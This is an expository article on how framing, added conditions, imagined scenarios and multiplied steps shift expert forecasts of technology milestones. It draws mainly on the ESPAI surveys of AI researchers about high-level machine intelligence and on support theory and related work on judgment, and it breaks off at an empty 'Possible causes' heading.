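# How Framing, Assumed Roles and Imagined Scenarios Change Expert Estimates of Technology Milestones

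## Timeline estimates and the ways a question can change them

Estimates of when a technology will reach a given capability often come from surveys of experts, and the answers depend partly on how the question is asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 how soon unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put that point 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by set years put it 34 years away.

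Surveys of AI experts on such questions go back at least to 2009. The research group AI Impacts ran one, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of a question and compares the results. Events also change the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest results, says the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2042 in the 2024 round. In the 2023 round, a change of wording moved the answer nearly as far as eight years of news about AI did.

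### A timeline is a curve

A milestone is a stated capability or performance level whose arrival someone could in principle check. An expert who cannot name its date can still say how likely it is to have arrived by each year, and that set of probabilities is the expert's timeline. The timeline can be written as F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of year t. Statisticians call F a cumulative distribution function. F never falls as t grows, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, treats such a curve as the answer an ideal forecaster would give.

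Take an invented engineer, Ana, and a robot that can fold any laundry. Her timeline might look like this:

| By the end of | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 2046 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the robot exists | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A surveyor can ask about this curve in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the surveyor supplies 10%, 50% and 90%, and Ana gives a year for each; for 50% she answers 2036. In the fixed-years framing, the surveyor supplies the years and Ana gives the probabilities; for 2036 she answers 50%. Both answers describe the same point, since F⁻¹(0.5) = 2036 implies F(2036) = 0.5. Grace and Salvatier's team call the two framings logically equivalent, except that a short survey samples different points of the curve in each. They add that their respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

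Ana's 50% year is the year by which she thinks the robot is as likely as not to have arrived, not her prediction of when it will come. She gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2060 or never. Someone who thinks a milestone will probably never arrive has no 50% year, even if a survey requires one. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data, Adamczewski (2024) advises against quoting the 50% year alone and prefers giving two points, such as the years for 20% and 80%.

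A higher probability by a given year means an earlier timeline. If Ana raised her figure for 2036 from 50% to 60%, her curve would cross 50% before 2036. A wording that lowers the probabilities therefore makes the timeline later. Two curves can also cross, so the direction of a shift can depend on which point is compared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, reports that between 2016 and 2023 the 50% year for the automation of all occupations moved earlier while the 10% year moved later.

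### Feasibility and adoption

A machine can be feasible long before it is widely used. A laboratory might show in 2030 that its system reads X-rays better and more cheaply than radiologists, yet hospitals might still employ radiologists in 2045 because of liability law, habit or the cost of new equipment. A forecast of feasibility, such as the laboratory result, can therefore be decades earlier than a forecast of adoption by hospitals, even if the forecasters agree about the technology.

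ESPAI's questions are about feasibility. For narrow tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. For the two broad milestones, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

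Readers easily lose the distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, treats technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation as separate forecasting targets. Yet it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that some respondents made the same mistake and took FAOL to require adoption despite the instruction. If so, those respondents forecast a later event than the one the survey described, and we can infer little from their late dates about how soon they think the machines could exist.

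### Five changes to a question

People use the word "framing" for at least five different things a questioner can do. These differ in how a coherent forecaster, meaning someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, can respond to them.

Rewording a question changes neither the event being forecast nor the information the forecaster has. If Ana is asked for a year instead of a probability, her answer should still reflect the same forecast. If the forecast shifts, that is a framing effect in the strict sense. The one complication is that wording can accidentally convey information, since a respondent may take a list of years as a hint about which dates the surveyors find plausible.

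Changing the event is another matter, and it can happen behind an unchanged name. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* defines HLMI by every task. An earlier survey, on which its definition builds, required a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of machine-learning researchers, uses the same four letters for machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. A coherent forecaster may give these milestones different dates, though only in one direction. If the arrival of a harder milestone would guarantee that an easier one has also arrived, then for every year t

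P(harder milestone by t) ≤ P(easier milestone by t).

A consistent forecast never places an easier milestone later than a harder one. This rule is hard to apply to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents put FAOL decades later, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They call the gap a framing effect only to the extent that the two definitions describe the same event.

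Adding a condition turns the answer into a conditional estimate: a probability on the assumption that something else is true. The HLMI question came with the assumption that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. A coherent forecaster may well give different answers with and without the assumption, but the rules of probability limit the difference. Suppose Ana gives a milestone 50% by 2050 if science goes on undisturbed and 10% if a war or collapse disrupts it, and she puts the chance of undisturbed science at 80%. Her unconditional answer has to be

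0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Even if disruption made the milestone impossible, her estimate could not fall below 40%. A condition that the respondent thinks very likely to hold therefore cannot justify a large shift. If the gap is wide, either the respondent thinks disruption quite likely or the gap has some other cause.

A questioner can also ask for an answer from another role or vantage point, usually by asking what other people think. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers predicted how their own field and the public would answer a question about subjective experience in AI systems. With the date fixed, their predictions averaged 44% for researchers and 53% for the public, although the median was 50% for both. A coherent forecaster may give different figures for the two groups, because the questions concern different people's beliefs, and neither figure has to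 match the forecaster's own view.

A forecast of what other people will say can be misreported as a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique on a discussion forum, pointed out that the institute had presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario itself. But a panelist who was certain that 23 of every 100 colleagues would pick "rapid" and the other 77 something slower should answer 23% to the question about shares and 0% to a question about whether most of the panel would pick it. The institute then restored the original wording in its report, as a commenter noted under the Forecasting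 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

In role thinking, a forecaster tries to reason as another person would, without acting the part. The resulting estimate represents that person's view. The forecaster's own estimate should change only if the exercise turned up a consideration the forecaster had missed. The same applies when forecasters suppose that a milestone has already arrived and explain how it came about, because supposing this is not evidence that it will arrive.

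The effect of having someone imagine a scenario, a connected story of how events could lead to an outcome, is the hardest to judge. Experts can learn from a scenario because they have not weighed every path to the milestone. A forecaster who had would have no reason to change her estimate. Ana would be right to move her timeline earlier if she learned from a story that the robot needs only a better gripper, which she had overlooked, but wrong to make the same shift just because the story made one route more vivid. The size of the shift is not enough to tell which happened.

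### When a shift is an error

One way to find errors in a set of answers is to check whether they are coherent, meaning that they could all belong to one consistent set of beliefs. Grace gives a simple example in *FAQ*, her 2025 replies to questions about the survey's method. Anyone who sees a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance that it ever does.

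No single ESPAI respondent broke the rule about dates and probabilities, because each saw only one framing. The conflict is between two randomly assigned groups. Their medians can be compared fairly, but their averages can't, since a few respondents who give enormous numbers of years can change the average year by almost any amount. If the median 50% year in one group is 20 years away, half of that group have curves that reach 50% by year 20, so the group's median probability for year 20 must also be 50%. The other group is a random sample of the same researchers, so its median should be close to that. In the raw HLMI answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the group that gave years had a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, but the group that gave probabilities had a median of 30% for year 20.

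At least one of these figures must be wrong, and one can say by how much at the least. Let r be the probability that the available evidence best supports, whatever it is. For any two answers p and q to the same question,

|p − r| + |q − r| ≥ |p − q|.

With answers of 50% and 30%, the two errors add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one answer is off by 10 points or more, but the inequality does not show which one. If r is 50%, the estimate from the group that gave probabilities is too late; if r is 30%, the estimate from the group that gave years is too early; if r is 5%, both are too early. Grace and colleagues count large framing effects as evidence that even the aggregate answers are not an accurate guide. That seems right, but the effects do not show the direction of the error, so they give no reason to prefer the later answer or the earlier one.

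Judging the accuracy of estimates requires comparing them with what happened. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right, since events with a 30% chance do happen. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the milestones given an 80% chance should arrive on time. Calibration is not enough by itself. Suppose five of ten milestones arrive by the deadline. Ben gave each a 50% chance. Carla gave 80% to five, of which four arrived, and 20% to the other five, of which one arrived. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Carla distinguished the likely milestones from the unlikely ones.

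The Brier score captures the difference. For each forecast one takes the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared gaps over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)².

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Ben's gap is 0.5 every time, so he scores 0.5² = 0.25. Carla has eight gaps of 0.2 and two of 0.8, so she scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

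Under this score, which of two conflicting answers is better depends on the outcome, so coherence cannot identify it. If the milestone arrives by year 20, an answer of 50% scores 0.25 and an answer of 30% scores 0.49. If it does not arrive, they score 0.25 and 0.09. Averaging the two answers gives a small gain without knowing the outcome. The average, 40%, scores 0.36 or 0.16, in either case 0.01 better than the expected score from choosing between them by coin toss. Grace and colleagues averaged the two framings in 2017 because they found no clear guidance on which was more accurate. That is a sensible hedge, but if both framings bias answers in the same direction, the average will be biased too.

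Nobody can score HLMI forecasts yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The narrower milestones are more useful for checking accuracy because respondents in 2016 expected 20 of the 32 on their list to be feasible within ten years, and those ten years have now passed.

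## Why different descriptions of one event get different probabilities

People often give the same event different probabilities when its description changes. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description tends to get a higher probability. Several other theories also explain why wording might change an expert's estimate of a milestone, but they disagree about the direction of the change.

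### Support theory and unpacking

Suppose a forecaster compares two descriptions, A and B, exactly one of which will turn out to be true. Support theory assumes that each has some support, written s(A) and s(B), a number for how strong the evidence for it seems to that person. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Ordinary probabilities could take this form too. The difference lies in how support responds to detail. If A means the same as "A₁ or A₂", and A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true, then

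s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a description of an event with a list of its parts. They call the resulting pattern "subadditivity" because the whole gets no more support than the sum of its parts, and usually less.

Suppose a surveyor asks Ben whether AI will enable a robot to fold any laundry by 2035. His support for "yes" is 2 and for "no" is 3, so he answers 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%. The surveyor could instead have asked whether AI will do this by 2035 through a better gripper, training in simulation or some other route, counting whichever works first. The event is the same, but if Ben's support for the three routes is 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, his total support for "yes" would be 3, and he would answer 3 / (3 + 3) = 50%.

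The total rises further if the surveyor asks about each route separately. When Ben judges the gripper alone, he groups the other two routes into the vague alternative "not that way", which has less support than it would if its contents were listed. With support of 3.6, 4.0 and 4.2 for the three vague alternatives, he gives the routes 25%, 20% and 16%, which add up to 61%. An analyst who adds up separately judged routes will therefore get an earlier timeline than one who asks about the milestone in general.

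Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect. If the surveyor lists reasons why the robot might not exist by 2035, such as expensive parts, slow hands or a loss of funding, support for "no" might rise from 3 to 4.5. Ben's answer then falls to 2 / (2 + 4.5) = 31%. With both sides unpacked, his answer is 3 / (3 + 4.5) = 40% again, but only because both of these invented numbers grow by half.

Tversky and Koehler report that their experiments confirmed both shifts. Subadditivity was also stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, so asking "in how many of 100 similar projects?" might reduce it. As with Ana and the gripper, whether Ben was right to raise his answer depends on whether the list reminded him of a route he had overlooked.

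### An outcome with a cause attached

Unpacking leaves the event unchanged. Adding a detail to an event makes it narrower, so its probability can only fall or stay the same:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters respect this rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension in 1983. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

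The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. A similar comparison gave 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students, the estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

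The first effect is only a third of a percentage point, but it is large in relative terms, a factor of about 3.4. A suspension with an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension with or without one, so at least one of the estimates must be off by a factor of 1.8 or more, the square root of 3.4. Relations were not suspended in 1983, which is consistent with both estimates.

A commenter on the *Conjunction Fallacy* page of the forum LessWrong noted that the gap does not show which estimate to correct. If the forecasters had not thought of Poland, 0.14% was the worse estimate.

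Some critics doubt that such results show errors. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this line of research do not violate probability theory. No forecaster at the Istanbul congress violated it, since each one, like each ESPAI respondent, saw only one version of a question. However, another version of *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this design also rules out one innocent explanation, because people who never saw the invasion mentioned could not have taken the plain question to mean "suspension without invasion".

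Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are together. A break in relations is quite likely if the Soviet Union invades Poland, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both will happen. An experiment on heart attacks suggests that the causal link matters. When they asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack or to have had one and be over 55, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the question concerned one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the equivalent error.

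For milestones, this predicts that "a company develops a cheap robot hand, and robots fold any laundry by 2035" will seem more probable than the second half alone. The difference should be smaller for experts who would have thought of the cause anyway. Tversky and Kahneman similarly guess that the oil story had less effect because a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind.

### How a question divides the future

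Surveyors who ask when a milestone will arrive often have to divide the future into intervals. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), showed that people's probabilities lean toward an equal share for each possibility the question lists. They suggest that people start from equal shares, which psychologists call an ignorance prior, and adjust too little for what they know. Dividing the same possibilities differently changes the starting point and therefore the answer, an effect called partition dependence.

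*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a weighted sum of the support for an event and a prior belief in equal chances. With n possibilities, one can write this as

P(E) = w × q(E) + (1 − w) × 1/n,

where q(E) is the probability the person's evidence alone would suggest and w is the weight on that evidence. Suppose Ana's evidence suggests a 30% chance that a milestone arrives by 2035, and w is 0.6. Her answer then depends on the intervals:

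| Intervals in the question | Equal share for "by 2035" | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035; later or never | 1/2 | 38% |
| By 2029; 2030–2032; 2033–2035; later or never | 3/4 | 48% |
| By 2035; 2036–2050; 2051–2100; later or never | 1/4 | 28% |

Adding intervals before 2035 makes her timeline earlier, and adding them after 2035 makes it later. A question with three scenarios, like the one the LEAP panel answered, should similarly pull the probability of each scenario toward one third. If the surveyor asks separate yes-or-no questions about 2035 and 2040, both answers contain the same equal-share term, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference is still too small because w is below 1.

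The experiments behind the theory used wording alone to change which possibilities people considered. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. In another study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with wording that brought all the candidates to mind.

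Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of these studies with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect for the job candidate and found the effect again for most of the questions people had to answer in near ignorance. One of those questions and a study of real choices gave it no consistent support. So the effect seems real but less dependable than the 2003 results suggested. The letter study matters most for technology forecasts, since experts on a technology also have some evidence to go on.

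None of this makes any one partition correct. In the table, 28% is the answer closest to Ana's evidence only because one quarter happens to be near 30%.

### What a forecaster can picture

In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky described the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a course of events that leads to it. A forecaster who can picture the laundry robot moving from laboratory to factory will give it a higher probability than one who can't, even if both have the same evidence. A forecaster who has spent a year fixing robot hands may find failure much easier to imagine, and would then estimate a later date.

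*Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983) reports a related test. Students read about a man under police investigation and ranked possible findings from most to least probable. One finding was that he had killed an employee, but half the students saw a version that added a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. Students ranked the version with the motive as more probable on average (2.90 against 3.17, where lower means more probable), even though the version without it covers killings for any reason, including that one. The paper's abstract adds that people can find a specific case easier to imagine or recall than the broader category that contains it.

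Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate its probability. They reasoned that a plan succeeds through one chain of likely steps but can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely, so success makes a better story even when failure is equally probable. The arrival of a technology resembles the success of a plan, so scenarios should lead forecasters to expect it sooner. Experiments in which forecasters build their own scenarios test this idea more directly.

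How abstractly people think might also affect their estimates. Construal level theory holds that people represent distant things by their general features and near things by their details, and that an improbable event counts as distant. Wakslak and Trope (2008), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, proposed that thinking abstractly might in turn make events seem less probable. In a series of studies, people led to think abstractly gave lower probability estimates than people led to think concretely, even when the task used to prompt that thinking was unrelated to the events they judged. If the same effect applies to milestones, people should give a later timeline for "machines will automate research" than for a description of the same capability in terms of what the machines would do in a laboratory on a given day.

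The replication record is mixed, and it mostly concerns the original direction of the link, from how likely an event seems to how abstractly people think about it. *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (Wakslak, Trope and colleagues, 2006) reported that people think more abstractly about unlikely events. *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020) closely repeated two of those experiments, with 115 and 120 people where the originals had 20 and 34, and did not find the effect. These replications did not test the claim about probability estimates, but they weaken the theory it came from.

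In *Thinking concretely increases the perceived likelihood of risks*, Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016) found that concrete thinking raised estimates of risk. They also checked accuracy, which few studies in this field do. They reported that changing how abstractly lay people thought could improve their estimates of both small and large probabilities. For professional risk managers, concrete thinking could improve estimates of common events, but abstract thinking did not make estimates of extremely unlikely events more accurate. The value of concrete thinking thus seems to depend on whether the event is common, which nobody knows in advance for a technology milestone.

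### Multiplying required steps

A forecaster can also split a milestone into steps that all have to happen, estimate each one, and multiply. The result falls quickly as the list grows. Ten steps at 60% each give

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%,

and ten steps at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or 11%. To reach 50% overall, each of the ten would need about 93%, and many forecasters hesitate to be that confident about anything uncertain.

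A well-known use of this method is an essay that Ari Allyn-Feuer, then at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then at OpenAI, entered in a contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. They define transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Five of their ten steps concern technology:

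| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |

These multiply to about 1.1%. The other five are the chances that regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression do not derail progress. They range from 70% to 95% and multiply to 38%.

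Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds". Halving every step's chance of failure, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 16% chance becomes 58%, raises the result thirtyfold, from 0.4% to 12%. The original figure is also low partly because the milestone is demanding. They said they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AI as smart as humans.

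Commenters objected that the steps are correlated. The same progress that lowers running costs would probably also attract money for chip factories, so both steps are likely to succeed or fail together. Correlation can greatly raise the chance that every step succeeds. If ten steps each have a 60% chance and all depend entirely on one investor's decision, the chance that all ten succeed is 60%, about a hundred times the 0.6% you get by multiplying the ten probabilities.

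Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. For chips, they said, their estimate without that assumption would have been much lower than 46%. The reply is mathematically sound, since

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

holds however closely the steps are connected. What remains in dispute is whether the numbers really are conditional. One commenter pointed out that the essay gives a depression the same 10% chance over 20 years whether or not the world is on track for transformative AGI. But that example hardly matters, because removing the depression step altogether only raises the result from 0.40% to 0.42%. An estimate of 16% for running costs that fails to take the first two steps fully into account would matter far more.

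A different objection seems harder to answer. Multiplying the probabilities is right only if every step is required, but a surplus in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. Very efficient algorithms, for instance, would need fewer chips. One commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetric, the sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are is 1/2⁵, about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they did not reason in this way and had averaged over a wide range of computing needs. That deals with part of the problem, but the list has a step for a war that delays AGI and none for a war that speeds it up, which one of the commenters thought could happen.

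The error is called the multiple-stage fallacy, and its best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump was unlikely to win the Republican nomination. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each of the last two of six stages. A candidate who had already passed the first four would probably have had better odds than that. Still, this is one case, chosen after the outcome was known. A commenter on the AGI essay objected that the name was based on two examples, this one and another that nobody could yet judge. So there is good reason to distrust estimates that multiply many probabilities, but little measured evidence that they do worse than other methods.

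Lists of alternative routes can mislead in the other direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. If any one of ten independent routes would be enough and each has a 10% chance, the milestone's chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 40%. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance by intuition, so here too the length of the list determines much of the estimate.

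### The inside view and the outside view

All these lists and stories come from the details of the case. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this approach the inside view in a 1993 paper and contrasted it with the outside view, in which a forecaster sets the details aside and asks how similar cases turned out. Their example was a team that Kahneman had joined to write a school curriculum. Its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished after eight years.

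In that case the outside view gave a later and more accurate estimate. For technology milestones it may not be later or more accurate, because the estimate depends on which cases are chosen as similar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared AGI with self-driving cars, which had taken longer than their developers expected, and cited AI scientists' record of overconfidence. Someone who used the same method but chose tasks that machines had mastered sooner than experts expected would get an earlier timeline.

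Forecasters can also take an outside view of a method by looking at how well it has worked before. One critic of the AGI essay doubted that multiplying the probabilities of steps would have worked well on historical examples, and asked for the method's track record. Sanders had done well in SciCast, a forecasting tournament on science and technology, but he advised readers not to put much weight on that. Success in a tournament also would not show how well this method works.

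### Which way the theories point

Most of the theories predict a direction only once it is clear what the questioner has done:

| What the questioner does | Theory | Predicted timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Lists routes to the milestone | Support theory | Earlier |
| Lists reasons for missing the date | Support theory | Later |
| Adds a plausible cause | Conjunction error | Earlier |
| Adds intervals before the date | Partition dependence | Earlier |
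| Adds intervals after the date | Partition dependence | Later |
| Makes arrival easy to picture | Simulation heuristic | Earlier |
| Describes the milestone abstractly | Construal level theory | Later |
| Asks for many required steps and multiplies | Multiplied steps | Later |
| Asks how similar cases turned out | Outside view | Depends on the cases |

The sharpest conflict is that the same list of steps should make a milestone seem more likely when told as a story in which each step causes the next, but makes it look almost impossible when each step is given its own probability and the probabilities are multiplied. Support theory helps explain the low estimate, because every required step is also a way to fail, so listing the steps unpacks "not by 2043". A survey that gave researchers the same steps in both forms could measure the difference.

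Support theory and partition dependence both predict that listing routes to a milestone raises the estimate, but their predictions differ for implausible routes. Under support theory, adding a route that nobody believes in should hardly change Ben's answer, because it gives "yes" almost no extra support. Under partition dependence, his answer should still rise if he leans toward giving each listed entry an equal share of the probability, because "yes" now has one more entry.

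Support theory also conflicts with the claim that abstract thinking lowers the probability people give to whatever event they consider. Under support theory, the judged probabilities that a milestone will and will not arrive by 2035 add up to 100%. If the claim about abstract thinking is right, they should add up to less than 100% among people who think abstractly. A surveyor could test this by asking half of these people how likely the milestone is to arrive by 2035 and the other half how likely it is not to.

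## Surveys that ask for a date or for a probability

Since 2016, ESPAI has compared asking for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached with asking for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. Respondents who give probabilities have consistently produced later timelines than respondents who give years. None of the theories above directly predicts the effect of this change in wording.

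### How ESPAI produces a timeline

ESPAI's organisers invite researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. They kept the invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong views on the future of AI would not be especially likely to take part, and they offered each participant $50 or an equivalent donation. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

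The people who replied may still differ from those who did not. That could distort the timelines, but it would affect answers under both framings alike, because respondents were assigned a framing at random. Each respondent saw the same framing in every question about timing.

Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Those in the fixed-years framing give the probability that it will be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50, because the organisers kept a mistake from an earlier round for consistency. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions match those of 2016 and 2022.

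Either way, each respondent supplies three points on a curve. To fill in the rest, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers:

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx.

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent, they choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. Suppose Ben gives 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 has probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% by those years.

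A curve with two adjustable parameters cannot always pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to that person's answers implied 99.98%. When he refitted the data with curves that pass exactly through all three points, the aggregate barely changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The last step is to average the N individual curves at each year:

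F̄(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t).

Newspapers quote the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, that year was 2047, based on the combined answers from both framings.

### The size of the effect

Grace and colleagues point out that both 2023 figures for HLMI, 17 years from respondents who gave years and 34 from those who gave probabilities, are below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The framing effect therefore did not hide the change in researchers' expectations between the rounds. Grace and colleagues also compared the two rounds within the fixed-probabilities framing alone and found a shift too large to put down to chance (p = 0.0001).

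The effect had already appeared in 2016, and not only among experts. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that both AI researchers and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, gave later timelines when asked for probabilities than when asked for dates. AI Impacts called the evidence "modest" at the time, but it has become stronger because the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds produced the same result.

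The latest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio gives the survey's 50% year for HLMI as 2042, about 18 years after the survey, without separating the framings. If the two framings still produced answers that differed by a factor of two, those answers would be roughly 13 and 26 years for a combined figure of 18.

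### The raw answers from 2023

The fitted curves add assumptions of their own, so it helps to look at what respondents typed. Adamczewski's tables give these medians for HLMI:

| Chance of HLMI | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who gave years | 5 years | not asked | 20 years | 50 years |
| Respondents who gave probabilities | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | not reached |

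Respondents who gave probabilities placed both the 10% and 50% points twice as far away as those who gave dates. Their answers can be nearly reproduced by doubling θ in the gamma curve that fits the other group, which doubles every time on the curve. The stretched curve gives 10%, 24% and 50% at years 10, 20 and 40, and the actual medians were 10%, 30% and 50%. The two groups seem to expect distributions of the same shape but on different timescales.

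The gap between the two question formats is modest among optimists but much wider among sceptics, which the medians do not show. Among respondents who gave years, the earliest 15% expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50% within 7 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the most optimistic 15% put the chance at 50% or more within 10 years. About 85% of the respondents who gave years expected the chance to reach 50% within 50 years, but only about half of those who gave probabilities put it at 50% or more within 40 years. The ten extra years would explain some of this difference, but probably not most of it.

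Adamczewski gives the example of a narrower milestone, a machine that can do the job of a retail salesperson. Half of the respondents who gave probabilities thought this at least 50% likely by 2043. Of those who gave the year by which they thought it 50% likely, 85% named 2043 or earlier. Both percentages measure the share of researchers who think the milestone at least 50% likely by 2043, so random assignment should have made them nearly equal.

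Still, researchers who saw the same wording disagreed even more. When asked about 2043, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 30% to 90%. The framing therefore moves the group's answer a long way but is a poor predictor of any one researcher's answer.

For the full automation of labor (FAOL), the two question forms can be compared only at low probabilities. Respondents asked for years gave a median of 40 years for a 10% chance, and those asked for probabilities gave a median of 10% at 50 years, the last horizon on their form. When a respondent gives 10% at that horizon, the year for a 50% chance has to be extrapolated from the shape of the fitted curve.

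### Possible causes

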